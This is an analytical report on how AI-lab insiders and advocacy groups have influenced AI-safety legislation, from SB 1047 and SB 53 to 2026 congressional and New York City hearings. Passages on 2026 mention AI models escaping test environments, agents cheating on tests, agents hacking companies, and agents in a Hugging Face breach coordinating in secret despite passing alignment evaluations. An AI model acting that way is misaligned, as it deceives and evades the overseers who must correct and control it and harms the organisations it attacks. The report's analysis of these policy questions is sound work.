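*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments, one on animal rights and one on climate change, with 2,772 participants in total. Participants read about a moderate group and another group in the same movement. The description of the moderates stayed the same, while the other group was more or less radical. Support for the moderates rose when the other group used radical tactics, such as destroying property, but radical aims did not have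 this effect. Participants saw the moderates as less extreme by contrast, so they identified with them and supported them more.

A field study found something similar. In November 2022 the British climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, the motorway around London, for a week. *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) reports surveys of more than 1,400 British adults before and after the protests. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental charity. Overall support for the charity rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. The study had no comparison group that missed the protests, so other events that month might explain part of a change this small.

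Neither result means that the radicals gained. *The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six earlier experiments in which extreme protest reduced support for the movement that used it. In five of the six, it also reduced support for the cause. Taken together, the studies suggest that extreme protest helps other groups but hurts the group that uses it.

The participants in these studies were bystanders from the general public, and none of the researchers asked oil company employees what they thought of Friends of the Earth after a blockade. The mechanism that Simpson and colleagues found depends on people identifying with the moderates, which bystanders can do without giving anything up. A lab employee already identifies with the group under attack. To that person, a hunger striker might make ARI look reasonable or might make the whole movement look like an enemy,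 and the experiments don't show which.

The moderate group benefited from its contrast with the radical one, and adopting the radical group's language reduces that contrast. If the mechanism works on insiders at all, a moderate group like Encode might gain from Stop AI's presence but lose by signing letters that sound more like Stop AI. However, the effect also came from differences in tactics, and a signed letter to Senate leaders is a very moderate tactic.

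The size of the average effect matters less for insiders than for voters. A shift of two or three percentage points in public opinion helps a campaign because there are millions of voters. But campaigns need a few particular insiders who know the facts and are willing to testify, and an average is of little use in predicting what those people will do. A campaign could lose more from one safety lead deciding not to help than it would gain from a hundred lukewarm signatories.

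### Asking lab staff directly

A survey could settle some of this. The closest precedent is Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues' *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023). They asked 92 experts at labs, universities and civil society groups whether they agreed with 50 statements about what leading labs should do, and 51 replied. Of those, 98% agreed that labs should assess risks before releasing a model and should accept third-party audits. Lab employees agreed with the statements more, on average, than respondents from universities and civil society did.

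The support for audits in Schuett and colleagues' survey is encouraging for anyone drafting a bill, since mandatory audits were part of SB 1047 and are now law in Illinois. But the researchers surveyed leading experts, not ordinary staff, and almost half of those experts did not reply. The survey's statements were also about good practice, and someone can think every lab should have an auditor and still oppose a law requiring one. The researchers did not ask how respondents felt about campaigners.

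A survey to test whether attacks on the whole industry drive insiders away would have to include employees who haven't signed public statements, because those who signed have not yet been put off. It would ask which statements they had seen and declined to sign, and why, before naming any campaign group. A university or polling firm would have to run it, because the employees who most dislike advocacy groups would be the least likely to answer a survey from one. The labs could probably run it best, but they have little reason to publish the results.

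## Does insiders' support change what lawmakers do?

If insiders' support has no effect on lawmakers, a campaign loses little by driving insiders away. The effect is hard to measure, because a legislator who acts soon after an employee letter may have planned to act anyway. The evidence is better when a legislator cites insiders as the reason for a decision, or when a bill changes in ways that match what insiders asked for. There is some evidence of both kinds from California in 2024 and 2025, and less from 2026.

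### The whistleblower clause in SB 1047

SB 1047 already had a whistleblower clause two months before the right-to-warn letter, when California's Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) analysed the bill for a hearing on 2 April. A developer could not stop employees from telling the attorney general that it was breaking the bill's rules, or punish them for it. The clause did not cover contractors or dangers that broke no rule. Senator Wiener told an Assembly hearing on 18 June that whistleblower protections had been in the bill "since the very beginning", according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024).

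Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) quoted the letter at the top of their analysis for that hearing. They had evidently read it in a hurry, since they dated it 2 June instead of 4 June and credited only OpenAI employees, leaving out the two signatories from Google DeepMind. The paragraphs they quoted are about human extinction and the companies' financial reasons to avoid oversight, not about whistleblowers. Staff used them to argue for the whole bill, which they said would strengthen the companies' "weak obligations" to share what they know about the risks.

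The whistleblower clause did not change that day, and its June summary has the same wording as the April one. But Wiener promised to work with the Assembly Judiciary Committee to expand the protections. The final bill protected contractors and unpaid advisers, and it covered reports of dangers that no law forbids, which addressed one of the letter's complaints about existing law.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the privacy committee, told *The Markup* that she helped add the protections because insiders had reported feeling muzzled by punitive non-disclosure agreements. No other legislator has so clearly named insiders as the reason for changing a frontier AI bill. Bauer-Kahan did not single out the letter, though. *Vox* had revealed OpenAI's exit agreements a few weeks before the letter, and OpenAI had also disbanded an internal safety group. The exit agreements probably mattered more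 than the signatures, since the agreements were what muzzled people.

Employers also did little to resist this change. Meta, Microsoft and Google wrote long letters against the bill but said little about its whistleblower provisions, and Google declined to comment on them when The Markup asked.

Opponents got changes in June too. Committee staff quoted two complaints from the California Chamber of Commerce. One was that the only exemption from the bill's duties required developers to show that a model was safe before training it, which they could not do without training it. The other was that developers would have to be able to shut down copies they no longer controlled. The committee abolished the exemption, which made the bill stricter, and limited the shutdown duty to a developer's own copies. Although the Chamber still strongly opposed the bill, these changes affected the bill's central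 duties, while insiders' complaints affected a clause that few people were fighting over.

The sponsors' main witnesses at the June hearing were Sneha Revanur, the 19-year-old founder of Encode Justice, and Ari Kagan, a startup founder representing Economic Security California Action. Neither was a lab employee. When Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin asked what harm there would be in waiting, Wiener answered with the history of data privacy and social media. A former employee who had seen a lab skip a safety procedure could have given a more direct answer.

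SB 1047 probably did not need insiders' support to pass the legislature. The Senate had approved it almost unanimously before their letter appeared, and the difficult decision was the governor's.

### What Newsom answered

Newsom vetoed the bill 20 days after more than a hundred current and former lab employees asked him to sign it. His veto message did not mention them or whistleblowers. He may still have considered their request, since a governor does not list everything he has read, but the reasons he gave show which arguments he thought he had to answer.

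Newsom accepted much of what the employees had told him. They had written that severe risks might come soon and that companies could reasonably test for them. He agreed that "safety protocols must be adopted" and disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. He also wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. He thereby rejected OpenAI's argument for federal rules, which Saunders and Kokotajlo had tried to refute in August.

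The governor objected to the bill's design. He thought that small, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the large ones it covered, and he wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can do. The signatories did not discuss computing thresholds, and they told him what they believed about the risks when he was asking for data on how fast capabilities were growing. Lab employees have more of that data than anyone, but most of it is confidential.

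More signatures of the same kind would probably not have changed Newsom's mind. A detailed defence of the threshold by people who train models might have helped a little, but opponents of the bill were also pressing him. In May he had warned that California could put itself "in a perilous position" by regulating too much. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) told the speaker of the Assembly on 19 August that recent amendments had improved the bill but left "substantial problems" in its basic construction. They had sent their concerns to Newsom four days earlier. Because they belonged to his own party, he could cite a technical disagreement among reasonable people without taking the companies' side.

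### Insiders' part in SB 53

Wiener brought back the whistleblower protections first. As introduced in early 2025, his new bill, SB 53, contained little besides those protections and a plan for a public computing cluster. The Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) had received no opposition to the bill by its April hearing. The committee's staff wrote that whistleblowers were "uniquely positioned" to find problems because government bodies lack the expertise to evaluate these models from outside, and that whistleblowers are often the last line of defence when companies put profit first.

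Neither Wiener nor the sponsors credited the right-to-warn signatories in the statements that the Senate committee printed, but the sponsors repeated the signatories' argument about the gap in whistleblower law. The signatories' letter may have influenced the sponsors, though an employment lawyer might have noticed the same gap without it.

After the veto, Newsom had asked a group of experts to advise the state. Its leaders included Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had opposed SB 1047. In June 2025 the group recommended transparency requirements and whistleblower protections, according to Bloomberg Law's *California AI Panel Calls for More Disclosure From Developers* (2025). Wiener then expanded SB 53 to match the recommendations. By July, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) were describing the bill as an attempt to carry them out. At that stage, its whistleblower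 protections covered employees and contractors.

The bill's whistleblower protections became much narrower between 2 and 5 September. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* attributes the change to pressure from AI companies, which feared bad publicity and the loss of trade secrets. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also recorded in September that the bill had changed "to address opposition concerns". Wiener said he could not recall the details, and the Senate did not release his communications with outside groups, so it is unclear who proposed the final wording.

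Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower protections. He told the San Francisco Public Press that if too many people were protected, some would use the protection unfairly against the companies, and that Encode took the labs' concerns about trade secrets seriously. So a campaign group that wanted good relations with the industry accepted a weaker safeguard for the industry's staff. Keeping the goodwill of a lab's management can conflict with the interests of its employees.

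When the legislature passed the bill, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision*, from Scott Wiener's office, credited Newsom's working group and quoted eight academics, startup founders and people from nonprofits who supported the bill, none of whom worked at a frontier lab. Others have given insiders more credit. Booth (2025), in *TIME*, linked the protections to concerns that staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind had raised. AIWI calls Kokotajlo "the catalyst" for the events that led to the protections, though AIWI's purpose is to support people like him.

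Most likely, insiders exposed a problem in 2024 that legislators kept trying to solve after they stopped mentioning the insiders. Insiders had less influence on the final wording, and in the decisive week the companies had more success than they did.

### Four responses in 2026

The security incidents of 2026 make it harder to isolate insiders' influence. The table lists lawmakers' main responses after the July statement and Coxon's resignation on 8 September.

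| Date | What lawmakers did | What they cited | Outcome by early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 August | Representative Josh Gottheimer endorsed the July statement and called for mandatory rules | Insiders' warnings and AI models hacking real organisations | No federal law |
| 3 September | Five sponsors of state AI laws asked the labs for a joint, verifiable agreement on pace | AI agents cheating on tests and hacking companies | No known agreement |
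| Week of 8 September | Members of Congress from both parties called for new rules | Coxon's resignation | No federal law |
| 5 October | The New York City Council questioned insiders and company staff while weighing ten AI bills | Insiders' testimony | No sign of a final vote |

In his office's *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026), Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, first cited "serious warnings from the people building" AI. But he justified mandatory rules by pointing to incidents in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped their test environments. He also went further than the petition's signatories, who had asked only for tools. He used their statement to call for binding rules on security, infrastructure and biological risks.

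The state sponsors did not mention the July statement, but they argued that only coordinated efforts "to pace the frontier of AI development" were likely to prevent a catastrophe. That wording is very close to the signatories' own, so legislators had apparently picked up the insiders' vocabulary within five weeks. They had not taken up the insiders' request. The signatories had turned to government, arguing that no company could slow down alone, while Bores and colleagues turned to the companies, arguing that government was too slow.

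The sponsors published their request as OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener. The request came five days before Coxon resigned, so his resignation can't have prompted it.

Coxon drew a broader reaction than earlier statements by OpenAI and Anthropic staff, according to the Reuters report *‘AI could kill all humans’* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026). Democrats led the calls for rules, but some Republicans who seldom take part in these debates joined them. Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas said that Congress could not ignore "the realities of AI", and Representative Anna Paulina Luna asked Speaker Mike Johnson for a special session. Johnson, who considered safety the companies' responsibility, does not appear to have called one.

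Senator Ted Cruz, whose committee oversees the Commerce Department, said on the television programme *The View* that he was working on a bill on catastrophic risks with the Senate majority leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Thune had told Reuters in late July that he had been working on it "for quite a while", so Coxon did not start the effort, though Coxon may have given Cruz a reason to publicise it. The bill was not one of the three that Hashim and colleagues compared in early December.

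### The New York City hearing

Coxon also appeared at the 5 October hearing, where council members could question him. It was the first hearing since 2022 in which all 51 members were invited to take part. Speaker Julie Menin had already put forward her package of AI bills in September, so his testimony did not prompt them, though the attention he received that month may have helped.

Coxon volunteered to testify. The council subpoenaed Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, a step it rarely takes. Coxon told members that humanity was "more likely than not" to lose control of AI on the current path. He added that AI now writes most of the code at the labs "and people do not check it that carefully anymore" (Gioino, 2026, *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control*). Council members can follow up on that claim with the companies, and only someone who had recently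 worked there could make it with authority.

Turner said he tried to change Google from inside. He opposed the company's deal with the Pentagon, which he said placed no restrictions on "killer robots or mass spying", and sent Demis Hassabis 25 pages of proposed contract terms and oversight measures. Hassabis passed them to two senior policy executives, but Turner said Google signed the deal before they had finished evaluating his proposals. He left in June. His account is some evidence against the hope that employees will achieve more through private memos than by speaking in public, although it is one case and he is describing his own failed effort.

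Kokotajlo's most striking testimony was that the agents behind the Hugging Face breach had "reasonable-looking scores on their alignment evaluations" but still coordinated in secret, and that OpenAI took days to find out. He had left OpenAI two years earlier, and an outside expert who had read the public accounts could have said much the same. But Kokotajlo had a reputation for having been right to worry about OpenAI.

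The council also questioned policy staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, who could not put a number on the worst-case risk. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, ignored a subpoena, and Menin planned to take it to court (Stan (2026), in *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’*). There is no sign that the court had ruled by early December. The bills may have limited effect because a city has much less power over a lab based in California than a state or Congress does.

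Lawmakers can subpoena former employees who dislike advocacy groups, which weakens the argument that campaigns must keep insiders friendly. But lawmakers have to know whom to call and what to ask, so an employee who has never complained in public is unlikely to receive a subpoena. Turner had published an essay about his departure in July, and Kokotajlo had been speaking publicly for two years.

### A mild statement and a harsh resignation

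Coxon drew more attention than the July signatories did. He also had a more visible effect on Congress, where members who usually avoided the subject spoke about it. The signatures gave Gottheimer something to endorse, but the New York council could question Coxon at length, which a committee could not do with 1,300 signatories.

Coxon's harshness explains only part of this. He had also signed the July statement, and he resigned after the Hugging Face breach, the release of Astra and weeks of news about both. Saunders and Kokotajlo criticized OpenAI just as severely in August 2024, and Newsom still vetoed the bill they were defending. If Coxon had resigned in that calmer year, he would probably have reached fewer readers and senators.

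The incidents seem to have moved legislators faster than any insider did, since the AI Kill Switch Act and a version of the FRONTIER Act came before the July statement. No bill introduced since then is clearly traceable to the statement or to Coxon, but the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act appeared in the months after he resigned, and their sponsors may have had him in mind.

However, someone has to explain an incident to lawmakers. OpenAI told the public what its agents had done, but the council learned from former employees that staff had stopped checking code carefully. A legislator who hears only the company's explanation may conclude that the company has fixed the problem.

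### Critics of the company or its representatives

California's Senate staff gave two reasons for protecting insiders: they can make up for a government's lack of expertise, and they can act as a last line of defence against a company's pursuit of profit. Any knowledgeable employee can do the first, including one sent by the company, but the second requires someone willing to contradict the company.

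Company representatives have had more success with the text of bills. Scott Wiener dropped the Frontier Models Division from SB 1047 after Anthropic asked for the change. In 2025 he wrote to several AI companies asking for suggestions on SB 53, and his spokesman said that Anthropic gave "technical assistance", according to the San Francisco Public Press. Newsom's experts also relied partly on the companies' official publications, citing the labs' own reporting as evidence of "concerning capability jumps" in a passage that Wiener's office quoted.

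Critics have done better at persuading lawmakers that a problem exists. Bauer-Kahan acted because of people who felt silenced. On 17 September 2024, Saunders told a US Senate hearing about OpenAI's exit agreements, and Senator Grassley and his colleagues introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act the following year. Saunders may have helped, but he was one of many people raising the issue by then.

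At the same hearing, David Evan Harris, a former Meta researcher, warned the senators that he had seen lobbyists in California ask legislators at the last moment to replace "shall" with "may", until the language meant nothing. The narrowing of SB 53 a year later broadly matched his warning. Harris now advises lawmakers on AI bills. Former employees who do this are less famous than Coxon but probably more useful in the last week of a session, because they can defend a clause while the companies' lobbyists are attacking it.

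A current employee who confirms a critic's account may persuade lawmakers. Reuters reported Coxon's accusations alongside a statement by Evan Hubinger, who still worked for Anthropic, that "AI could kill all humans." A senator could not easily dismiss Hubinger as a disgruntled former employee or as a spokesman protecting the company.

### Letters that suit the companies

Some campaigners suspect that insiders' letters help the companies get the rules they want. The labs have often preferred a single federal standard, which can be lenient or slow to arrive, to strict state laws. The July signatories addressed Washington, named no bill and had the approval of OpenAI and Anthropic. A lobbyist could cite them in Sacramento or Albany to argue that even the industry's worried staff think regulation should be left to the federal government. On 9 September, the day after Coxon resigned, OpenAI called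 for mandatory national safety requirements.

Companies have already used a compromise law in one state to argue against stricter rules in another. After California passed SB 53, OpenAI and a political committee partly funded by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, lobbied New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, to bring the stronger RAISE Act into line with it. Hochul's office sent legislators a draft that replaced their whole bill with wording taken almost verbatim from SB 53. According to the San Francisco Public Press, the sponsors resisted and kept some stronger provisions.

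The suspicion fits some employee statements much better than others. The September 2024 signatories asked a governor to sign a state law while OpenAI was arguing for federal rules. In December 2025, current and former lab employees asked Congress not to override state laws at all. The suspicion is harder to rule out for the July statement, but the lawmakers who have used it so far did not treat it as a reason to do less. Gottheimer used it to demand mandatory rules. The state sponsors, who borrowed its language, wrote that an agreement among the labs would not replace "robust actions at the state, federal, and/or international levels".

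Legislators can also cite a company's supportive statements when arguing for regulation. At the June 2024 hearing, Wiener reminded the committee of the labs' promises in Seoul and argued that good policy "means not just trusting that they'll do it". A campaign can use the July statement in the same way, by asking OpenAI and Anthropic to support a bill that would create the tools they endorsed. Insiders who draft the next statement could make it harder to misuse by adding a sentence saying they do not want federal action to weaken state laws. Some of their executives might then decline to sign, which would also be useful for legislators to know.
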